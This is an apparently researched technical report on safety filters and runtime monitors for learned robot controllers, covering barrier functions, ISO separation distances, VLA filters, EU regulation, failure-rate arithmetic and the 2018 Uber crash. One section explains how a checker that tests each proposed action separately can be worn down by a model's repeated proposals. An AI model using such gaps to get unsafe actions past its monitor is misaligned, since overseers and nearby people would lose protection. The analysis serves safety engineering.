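A control barrier function allows a safety filter to change a command only as much as necessary, without handing over control. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

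where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The margin can shrink by at most the fraction γ in each step, so it never falls below zero. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command.

Suppose the cart is 0.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so the margin h is 0.4 m. With γ = 0.1 and steps of 50 ms, the margin must be at least 0.36 m after the next step. If the learned controller kept the speed constant, the margin would fall to 0.3 m. Braking at about 2.4 m/s² leaves it at 0.36 m, so the filter applies that instead of the full 4 m/s². A larger γ would let the cart get closer to the wall before the filter overrode the controller.

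Delay can make this calculation dangerously wrong. If the distance measurement is 200 ms old, the cart has travelled another 0.4 m, so its true margin is zero and it needs full braking, but the filter still applies 2.4 m/s².

The usual remedy is to predict the state when the command takes effect and apply the inequality to that state. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) shows that this preserves the safety guarantee if the prediction is correct. The prediction has to include commands that the controller has sent but that have not yet taken effect. According to *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), it also requires accurate knowledge of the delay and of how the system moves, and the filter needs an extra margin to cover errors in either. At 2 m/s, misjudging the delay by 50 ms shifts the predicted position by 10 cm. A filter can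 therefore compensate more easily for a constant delay than for one that is shorter on average but irregular.

Filters have other weaknesses compared with Simplex. Jäger and colleagues note that small changes near the boundary can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. A valid barrier function is hard to find for a complicated robot with limited motor power. The optimisation that selects the command may also find no solution, or find one too late.

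Some designs combine the two approaches. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that simulates a library of fallback policies in parallel and discards those that would break a safety limit. The filter then uses one of the remaining policies to determine how much it must correct the command. In five simulation studies, this took milliseconds on average. Faster parallel hardware could let such a filter test more fallbacks or simulate further ahead.

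### When the safety case does not depend on the model

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves that it can leave out the learned model under three conditions:

- The check works out a whole set of permitted actions without relying on the model's proposals, and the probability that this set contains any unsafe action has a known upper limit.
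- The model has no other way to control the motors.
- Engineers have certified the fallback separately.

The probability of a safety violation during a run of T steps is then limited by

P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range that the state estimate allows. Each ε is the probability that the check permits an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the fallback and the design calculations. If the check uses a fixed calculation, every ε can be zero. Nothing in the formula depends on the model, so the limit holds even if an attacker replaces the model. A worse model only makes the fallback take over more often.

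For the cart, such a check would calculate which accelerations are safe at every position it might be in. If the measurement is accurate to within 5 cm, the check has to assume the wall is 5 cm closer than measured.

A common alternative is to test each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and the model makes a new proposal after each rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts one within k attempts is

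1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If each test has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 40% over 10 attempts and 92% over 50. Faster inference makes the problem worse because it leaves time for more attempts. In a 50 ms control period, a model that takes 50 ms can make one proposal, while one that takes 1 ms can make 50. A faster chip could therefore raise the risk from 5% to 92% with no change to the model or the test. Retries add no risk if the test makes the same error on every proposal, but a designer can't assume this. To keep the total risk below 5% over 50 attempts, the designer could reduce the error rate of each test to 0.1%.

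A second theorem in the same paper concerns situations that the sensors can't tell apart. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Then every check satisfies

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the upper limit on the check's risk in the dangerous situation, β is the probability that it refuses the action in the safe one, and δ measures how much the sensor readings differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the readings are identical and the check permits the action 95% of the time when it is safe, it also permits it 95% of the time when it is dangerous. More computing power doesn't change this. The designer has to add a sensor, rule out the dangerous situation in advance, or allow only actions that are safe in both.

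### Hazards that the rules do not capture

The main objection to rule-based checks is that the numbers they use leave out many hazards. The rover's monitor receives only three distances. A child and a cardboard box in the same place could produce the same three distances, although the child might run towards the rover. A filter that uses only a gripper's position and speed can't tell whether the gripper is holding a knife or a spoon.

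VLAs don't reliably make up for this. *HazardArena* (2026) tested them on matched pairs of scenes, one safe and one dangerous. Training on safe examples alone improved their performance in the safe scenes but also led them to carry out more hazardous actions in the dangerous ones. Adding a vision-language model as a safety layer could catch only hazards that the model recognised.

A learned model may be able to identify the hazard while a rule still enforces the limit. *From Words to Safety* (2025) does this for robot navigation. A language model turns a person's instruction into a constraint that follows a fixed template, a perception system locates the objects named in the constraint, and a filter enforces it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that the learned component also report its uncertainty, and report "unknown" in conditions it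 wasn't designed for, so that later checks can take this into account.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a division of labour in which the learned models update their interpretation about once a second. Between updates, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s could carry a knife 50 cm under limits meant for a spoon. Inference fast enough to allow an update every 50 ms would cut that distance to 2.5 cm.

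A fast model's interpretation can still be wrong. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* compared learned filters that received the exact positions of obstacles with filters that inferred them from images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but collisions were still frequent with the image-based filters in two of the tasks.

The consequences of an error depend on whether the learned model can only tighten the limits or can also relax them. If it can only remove actions that the rules permit, failing to detect a knife leaves the robot no less safe than the rules alone would. If it can relax a limit, for instance by letting the robot move faster when it detects no child, its errors can cause injuries. The model is then part of the safety function and needs its own safety evidence.

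### Safety filters on VLAs

A filter for a VLA can't treat every object as an obstacle, because the robot has to touch the one it is picking up. *VLSA* (2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the most likely obstacle, but that model is too slow to run in every control period. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the target from the VLA's own attention calculations, which takes 0.8 ms. A small neural network tracks the objects, and a barrier function keeps the gripper away from everything except the target. If the target is unclear, the filter treats all the objects as obstacles.

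The tests paired the filter with π0.5 on simulated household tasks. Some obstacles stayed still, and others moved for 1.5 seconds. The table averages the results over four groups of tasks. "Safe success" means the robot completed the task without a collision.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Safe success, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
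| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle position measured once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Positions updated every step | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

When the obstacle stayed still, the filter that measured its position only once worked slightly better, partly because the simulator gave it exact positions. It was little better than no filter when the obstacle moved.

The updating filter took 49.3 ms per step on average, just under the 50 ms available at 20 Hz. Park and colleagues do not report the slowest step, but some steps probably ran late because the average was so close to the limit. Although the VLA took 243 ms to produce eight actions, the filter could still check each action against current obstacle positions. A faster chip could shorten the 19 ms taken by the filter's tracking network, but speeding up the VLA would not make the filter faster.

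A collision rate of 27% is still far too high for a safety function. The filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow or upper arm can hit something. Errors in the estimated positions also cause collisions. Park and colleagues describe their barrier function as a practical margin rather than a formal guarantee. *VLPSA* (2026) extends this kind of protection to the whole arm and the object it is holding.

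*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different geometric filter on a version of π0.5 that had already been through safety training. The filter predicts the movement of the gripper and anything it carries, and stops the robot before the first action that would bring either too close to an obstacle. In 900 simulated attempts, it reduced the share with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. The share that succeeded without a violation hardly changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%. With the filter, the robot avoided a violation but failed to finish the task in about 68% of attempts.

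With an obstacle in its way, a physical arm completed its task without contact in all 20 attempts with the filter and in none of 20 without it. A system that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

The filter's calculation took 21 ms on average, the VLA's inference 48 ms and perception 171 ms. If these steps run one after another, perception accounts for more than two-thirds of the total delay, and making the VLA's inference instant would remove a fifth.

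## A robot arm that must stop before a worker reaches it

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has a simpler fallback than a humanoid because it stays upright when it stops. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains that a moving robot counts as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot slows as the person approaches and stops before they could reach it. When nobody is near, it can work at full speed without a fence.

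The check only compares two distances. The harder part is working out how large the minimum distance must be.

### The protective distance

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the minimum distance as a sum. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write it as

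Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes: the person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time).
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake: its speed × the reaction time.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
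- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre, where a person could reach out faster than they walk.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. With a reaction time of 200 ms, the sum before allowances is

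1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.15 m

The table separates the distance that depends on reaction time from the distance that depends on braking.

| Reaction time | Person and arm during reaction (m) | Person during braking (m) | Arm during braking (m) | Sum (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 20 ms | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 2 ms | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
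| Instant | 0 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Cutting the reaction time from 200 to 20 ms saves 0.47 m. Eliminating the remaining 20 ms would save only another 5 cm, because braking accounts for 92% of the distance. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) also finds that the person's movement and the robot's stopping distance dominate the formula in practice. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop. A person could walk 0.85 m in those 0.53 s, 0.69 m of it while the robot was braking.

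Slowing the arm down can help more than a faster computer. At 0.5 m/s, with the same braking force, the arm stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance. Even with a 200 ms reaction, the sum is 0.70 m, almost the same as for the full-speed arm with a 20 ms reaction.

A controller can also use the formula to calculate how fast the robot may move at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If S is the distance to the person, v the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration, T the reaction time and C all the allowances together, the limit is

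maximum robot speed = √(v² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v

With the person 1 m away and no allowances, the example arm could move at 0.84 m/s with a 200 ms reaction time, 1.37 m/s with 20 ms and 1.43 m/s with 2 ms. Cutting the reaction time from 200 ms to 20 ms would let the robot work noticeably faster near people, but cutting it further to 2 ms would add very little speed.

The allowances can easily exceed those last few centimetres. For a scanner whose smallest detectable object is 40 mm wide or less, the allowance C is usually 8 × (d − 14), where d is that width and both are in millimetres. A 30 mm setting therefore adds 128 mm. If a worker can reach over the protective field, the allowance can be as much as 1.2 m, according to Controls Drives Automation.

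*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula to a small shared workspace. Its allowances add 12 cm to the distance, and movement during the 80 ms reaction adds 9 cm. The paper describes the distance as conservative but assumes that the person moves at no more than 0.8 m/s. Using the standard 1.6 m/s would add another 18 cm, twice as much as the entire reaction time adds.

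### The standards since 2025

ISO (2016) published ISO/TS 15066 as a supplement to ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) incorporated most of the supplement's requirements into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, including a section on speed and separation monitoring and a mandatory annex on the separation distance. ISO/TS 15066 remains current, but ISO has listed it as due for revision since June 2025. A designer starting now should work from the 2025 edition, even though recent research still cites ISO/TS 15066 for the distance formula.

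The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. It covers industrial workplaces but not consumer products or service robots that the public can approach, so it does not apply to a humanoid tidying someone's home.

A related standard, ISO 13855, covers where to place scanners and other safeguards. It applies to people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. If someone ran at the example arm at 3 m/s, the separation needed with a 20 ms reaction time would rise from 0.68 m to 1.13 m. Whether the formula protects someone therefore depends on its assumptions about people as well as on the robot's timing.

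### Why the reaction time has to be a maximum

Suppose a designer sets the distance at 0.68 m because the system usually reacts in 20 ms, but one reaction takes 270 ms. The person and the arm meet after 262 ms, before the arm starts to brake. A distance based on the slowest reaction would have been 1.33 m.

ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) defines response time as a "maximum time". Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that a manufacturer who measures the whole system's response time has to use the highest of ten measurements. That is reasonable for brakes and fixed circuits, whose timing varies little. But ten measurements have only about a 1% chance of revealing a software delay that occurs once in 1,000 runs. A neural network in this system therefore needs either a proven time limit or a separate timer that stops the robot when the network's output is late.

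Certified laser scanners have known maximum response times, but they are not especially fast. SICK's *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1* (2026), a data sheet for one such scanner, gives 95 ms. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists times from 60 ms, for two scans, to 480 ms, for sixteen. More scans can help avoid false stops, for example from dust, but going from two scans to sixteen would add 1.09 m to the example arm's protective distance. Each scan takes 30 ms, so a faster processor would not bring the response below 60 ms unless the scanner also changed.

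Safety controllers and networks add less delay. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists an extra 6 or 10 ms for sending the signal over two common safety networks. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a UR10e arm configured to react within 4 ms and stop within 100 ms. Its protective distance is 0.236 m before sensor allowances, but a scanner with a 95 ms response time would let the person walk another 15 cm. Other robots react more slowly. With the SICK scanner, the robot in *Safe physical HRI* would take 195 ms to start braking, close to the slower case in the example.

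### Neural networks that locate people

A laser scanner measures the distance to an object without identifying it, so it also stops the robot for an automated cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from carts, so that the robot can keep a smaller distance from carts. This could save time, but if the system mistook a person for a cart, the robot would keep only the smaller distance from that person.

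Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four neural networks that locate people with a depth camera. In the tests, a robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby. When the person came too close, the robot slowed to between 5 and 20 cm/s instead of stopping, depending on which part of the body it might hit. At those speeds, contact should stay within the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066. The table shows each network's longest delay in five minutes of testing, including the time the robot took to slow down.

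| Method | Longest delay (ms) | Person's walk in that time (m) | Depth error (m) | Time per job (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 24.8 |
| Joint positions | 305 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 22.8 |
| Outline of the body | 559 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 25.6 |
| Outline of each body part | 812 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 22.8 |
| Laser scanner | not given | not given | not given | 27.0 |

The slowest network had more than half a second of extra delay but still tied for the shortest job time, because it located people more accurately than the others and was less likely to lose them when they were partly hidden.

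Faster inference would still help here. All four networks used the same camera and robot, so most of the 507 ms difference between the slowest and the fastest must come from image processing. Removing that difference would shorten the distance the person could walk by 0.81 m, far more than removing the last 20 ms does in the earlier example.

The networks also failed to detect a person at all in some poses, and faster inference would not fix that. Bricher and Müller describe the work as a feasibility study with one person and one task, not a certified safety system. Even in this experiment, the robot accepted speed changes only through a safety controller.

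### A language model that drafts the safety rule

In April 2026, a system appeared that uses a language model before the robot starts work and leaves it out of the running control loop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, prompt the model to interpret ISO 13849-1, a standard on the reliability of safety controls. The model identifies the quantities that matter, such as speed, delay and braking distance, along with the faults that the system must detect. The result is a condition that a computer can check:

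distance ≥ maximum closing speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

The language model drafts this condition, and engineers have to verify it before anyone uses it. While the robot works, a small neural network finds people in the camera images. Fixed code converts their positions to distances and, depending on the zone they are in, lets the robot run at full speed, limits its speed or stops it.

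The system runs on two identical low-cost boards, each with an RK3588 processor. Each board processes the images independently and monitors the other's voltage and regular status signals. This is meant to let one board keep protecting the worker if the other fails. The researchers timed 10,000 cycles across three scenes, which included a partly hidden worker and several workers at once. The table shows the scene with the longest total delay.

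| Part of the delay | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture and preparation | 7.5 | 24.6 |
| Neural network | 25.1 | 39.1 |
| Position and distance check | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| Whole path | 35.0 | 57.7 |

In all three scenes, the delay averaged 35 to 40 ms and the longest was 53 to 58 ms, excluding braking. These maximums are test measurements, not proven limits. The longest times for the three parts add up to 76 ms, and the test doesn't rule out all three occurring together. Using 76 ms instead of 58 ms would add about 5 cm to the example arm's protective distance. An instant neural network would shorten the distance by at most 10 cm.

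The fixed code also triggers an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds its time limit, and a separate hardware timer on each board covers the case where the software freezes.

The researchers also introduced faults deliberately. The system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 ms, a voltage drop in 38 ms and a lost status signal in 52 ms. A sensor fault took 2.01 seconds to detect, because the software waits two seconds to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time. The other board keeps working during that delay and during the 40 seconds a full restart takes. But a second board does not help if both cameras fail together or both networks miss the same person. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the system misses people, and they do not claim it is certified.

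The drafted rule has a more basic weakness: it leaves out how far the person walks while the robot brakes. For the example arm with a 58 ms delay, it requires

2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.38 m

The ISO/TS 15066 formula requires a separation distance of 0.78 m before allowances. At 0.38 m, the person would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.7 m/s. An installer could choose a larger stop zone, but the rule would not require one.

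Fixed code would enforce this mistake as reliably as it would a correct rule. But the rule fits on one line, so a reviewer can compare it with the standard and correct it before the robot runs. A faster chip would not change this part of the design, because the language model can take minutes or hours to draft a rule that engineers then review.

Speed could matter more for two further checks, which the researchers ran on a workstation because the boards are not yet powerful enough. One looks for unusual objects and the other for dangerous behaviour, such as a sudden fall. They scored 0.68 and 0.75 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the object check scored only 0.45 on one of its three datasets. Faster hardware could bring these checks into the control loop, but at this accuracy they should be allowed only to tighten the distance rule.

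## The EU Machinery Regulation and learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that uses a neural network to halt a robot when a worker is at risk will probably need outside approval to sell the robot in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on that date. It covers both consumer and industrial machines but excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so it is less clear whether it covers a domestic humanoid.

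### Which learned components need outside approval

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists products that always need an independent assessment. It includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". In this law, a safety component is a part or piece of software that a supplier sells separately. Part A also includes such systems when a manufacturer builds them into its own machine, but then the assessment covers only the learned system.

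The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. It can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine.

Part B includes conventional devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, and logic units that carry out safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) confirm that late standards do not create an exemption. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

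Part A applies only to the component that performs the safety function. A learned model that moves an arm, such as a VLA, needs this assessment if it is also responsible for stopping the arm near people, but not if a certified scanner with fixed logic does the stopping. This gives developers a reason to use a separate monitor, however fast the model runs.

The Machinery Regulation also requires autonomous control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to allow it to be corrected at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. A loop that decides 100 times a second makes about 3.2 billion decisions in a year of continuous operation. At 100 bytes per decision, a full record would take up about 315 GB.

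### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most neural networks stop learning before they are deployed, and nobody can change the weights built into a chip like the HC1. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model that no longer learns belongs in Part A.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads Part A as covering any model whose behaviour came from training, because the unpredictability comes from the training and remains after the weights are fixed. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the law's history supports it to some extent. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. A network in fixed silicon still depends on its training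 data and is just as hard to inspect. The Regulation also forbids a machine to change its own safety settings where this could create a hazard, so if Part A covered only models that keep learning in use, few products could both fall under it and comply with the rest of the law.

The opposite reading relies on a recital, a passage that explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it. The recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A hard-wired model cannot learn, but it is less clear that anyone "programmed" it, since its behaviour came from data. The HC1's replaceable adapters would weaken the case for an exemption, because developers can use them to train new behaviour.

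*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, describes many possible gradations between software that cannot learn and systems with open-ended functions. It doesn't take a side, and suggests that official guidance may settle the question. The European Commission planned to have a guide to the Regulation ready by 20 January 2027, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

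The broad reading better fits the law's stated reasons, and a manufacturer would be wise to plan for it. For a person detector sold separately, the choice of reading may not matter much. Even if a frozen detector falls outside Part A, it falls under Part B and needs outside assessment unless harmonised standards fully cover it. The choice matters more for a company that builds a frozen model into its own robot, because robots as such are on neither list.

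On the broad reading, a hard-wired chip may also conflict with the requirement that the machine can be corrected at all times, although a rule that blocks faulty outputs might satisfy it.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own requirements for high-risk systems, which include some safety components. A robot with a learned protective stop would originally have had to meet both these requirements and those of the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. In principle, a manufacturer will need one conformity assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French organisation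 that works on occupational risks.

The AI Act still determines which machinery systems are high-risk. The European Commission must write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Omnibus did not change the regulation's start date of January 2027 or its list of products that need outside assessment. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety functions for up to 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. EUROGIP noted in August 2026 that there were still no harmonised machinery standards on AI. Until such standards exist, manufacturers can rely on recognised standards under the AI Act.

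The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the Omnibus, give an example of a safety component: a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop to prevent injury. The draft also counts timing and latency errors as possible malfunctions, so a correct answer that arrives too late can still count as one.

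A component can also qualify because its malfunction would endanger people, even if its maker intended it for something else. A VLA that moves a heavy arm might qualify this way. It would be high-risk only if the law also required outside assessment of the product. That requirement is less likely if a separate, rule-based system handles the protective stop.

### Performance levels and AI

These laws do not specify how often a protective stop may fail, so engineers take that figure from standards. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

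| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10 to 100 | none |
| PL b | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 |

A robot's protective stop commonly has to reach PL d, or less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers calculate them from data on the parts, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Software does not wear out, so the standards control its faults through rules for design, review and testing. Neither approach suits a neural network well, because it can make mistakes on working hardware and an engineer cannot review millions of weights like lines of code. A failure rate per hour is still a useful measure for a network, but meeting a target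 rate would not be enough for certification.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but provides no method for approving a learned safety function. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, noted in its guidance that neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 13849-1 had specific requirements for AI at the time.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the German version of another ISO technical report, concerns machine learning and the general standard for assessing machine risks. Both reports offer guidance rather than requirements that a manufacturer can certify against. ISO and IEC have been working on TS 22440, a follow-up to TR 5469 that would provide such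 requirements.

### 360,000 decisions an hour

A loop that decides 100 times a second makes 360,000 decisions an hour. If every error is dangerous and the errors are independent, the target of one dangerous failure per million hours allows an error rate of

0.000001 ÷ 360,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per decision

or about 3 in a trillion. A network that is right 99.9% of the time would make 360 errors an hour. Running the loop ten times as fast would make the permitted error rate ten times lower.

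This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because missing a person in a single image delays a stop by only 10 ms. Suppose the stop fails only if the network misses a person in ten images in a row. Even if the network missed people in one image out of ten, the chance of ten consecutive misses would be 1 in 10 billion if the errors were independent. But images taken 10 ms apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a crouching worker in one image will probably miss the same worker in the next nine.

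At the other extreme, each error lasts for a person's entire approach. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, the network can miss no more than one approach in 10 million. That limit is the same at 10 decisions per second as at 1,000, so faster inference does not make it easier to meet.

### Why voting helps less than it seems

A fast chip could also run several models on each image and let them vote. With three models, the result is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If each has an error rate p of 1 in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the combined error rate is

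3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

This is about 3 in a million, over 300 times better than one model. It still means about one error an hour at 100 decisions per second.

The designer could instead let any one of the three models trigger a protective stop. The robot would then fail to stop only if all three missed the person, which would happen in one image in a billion. That is still 360 times the permitted rate, and the robot would make up to three times as many false stops as with one model.

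Safety engineers use duplicated hardware for a similar reason. DGUV calls the aim single-fault safety, meaning that if one channel fails, the other still protects the worker, and fault detection brings the machine to a safe state. This works well when parts break at different times and self-tests can find the broken one. But three networks trained on the same data may all miss a worker in an unusual pose, and a self-test would find nothing broken. If they share a camera, glare can make all three fail at once.

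Suppose a fraction s of each model's errors occurs in all the models at once, and the rest are independent. Voting cannot remove the shared errors, so the combined error rate is at least s × p. The table shows errors per hour for a majority vote at 100 decisions per second, with p again at 1 in 1,000.

| Models | No shared errors | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 360 | 360 | 360 |
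| Three | 1.1 | 4.7 | 37 |
| Nine | 0.00000005 | 3.6 | 36 |

If their errors were independent, nine models would easily meet the target of 0.000001 errors an hour. If they share 1% of their errors, they miss the target by a factor of more than 3 million, and adding more models barely helps. They would meet the target only if they shared no more than about 3 in a billion of their errors.

Different sensors and separately collected training data reduce the overlap in failures. For example, a laser scanner can detect a worker whom a camera misses because of glare. Such differences probably improve safety more than running extra models on the same images, but the manufacturer would still need evidence of how often both systems fail together.

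### The limits of testing

To show with 95% confidence that a function has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure. That would take one robot 342 years. A thousand robots running continuously could do it in about four months, but if they all worked in similar factories, the result would be weak evidence about other places. If the manufacturer retrained the model after a failure, it would have to repeat most of those hours. Fixed weights help because results from earlier units still apply to later units running the same model.

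Fast inference would let a manufacturer replay recorded images faster than real time, but someone would first have to record 3 million hours of people working near robots, under conditions that represent the robot's actual use. At 100 images per second, those recordings would contain about a trillion images, which a hundred systems could process in less than two weeks at 10,000 images per second each. Replaying 1,000 hours of recordings 3,000 times would mostly reproduce the same errors. Simulation could supply more scenes, but the manufacturer would then have to show that success in them predicts success around real people.

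Faster inference therefore allows a check to run more often, but it does not show that the check is reliable. A manufacturer can still benefit from a fast learned detector by using it to trigger stops beyond those of a certified scanner, as long as the scanner and its fixed logic meet the required performance level on their own.

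## The 2018 Uber crash and safety checkers in automated driving

Cars have had separate emergency braking systems for years, and a fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a developer switches one off. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline from the car's records. Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never braked hard.

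### The last 5.6 seconds

The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from that class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and then usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

The table gives the distance the car covered in each interval, calculated from the reported speeds and rounded to the nearest metre.

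| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and prediction | Distance covered before next row (m) | Distance to impact (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | 8 | 110 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, stationary | 20 | 102 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Alternates between vehicle and other; stationary or moving along the next lane | 32 | 82 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary, then moving along the next lane | 22 | 50 |
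| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | 6 | 28 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; system suppresses braking | 19 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | 4 | 4 |

The total of 110 m is close to the NTSB's estimate of about 350 feet (107 m). The car travelled 88 m between first detecting the woman and recognising an emergency. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks.

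### One second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within those limits after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

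The operator was streaming a video on a phone. The operator looked up about a second before impact and steered 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

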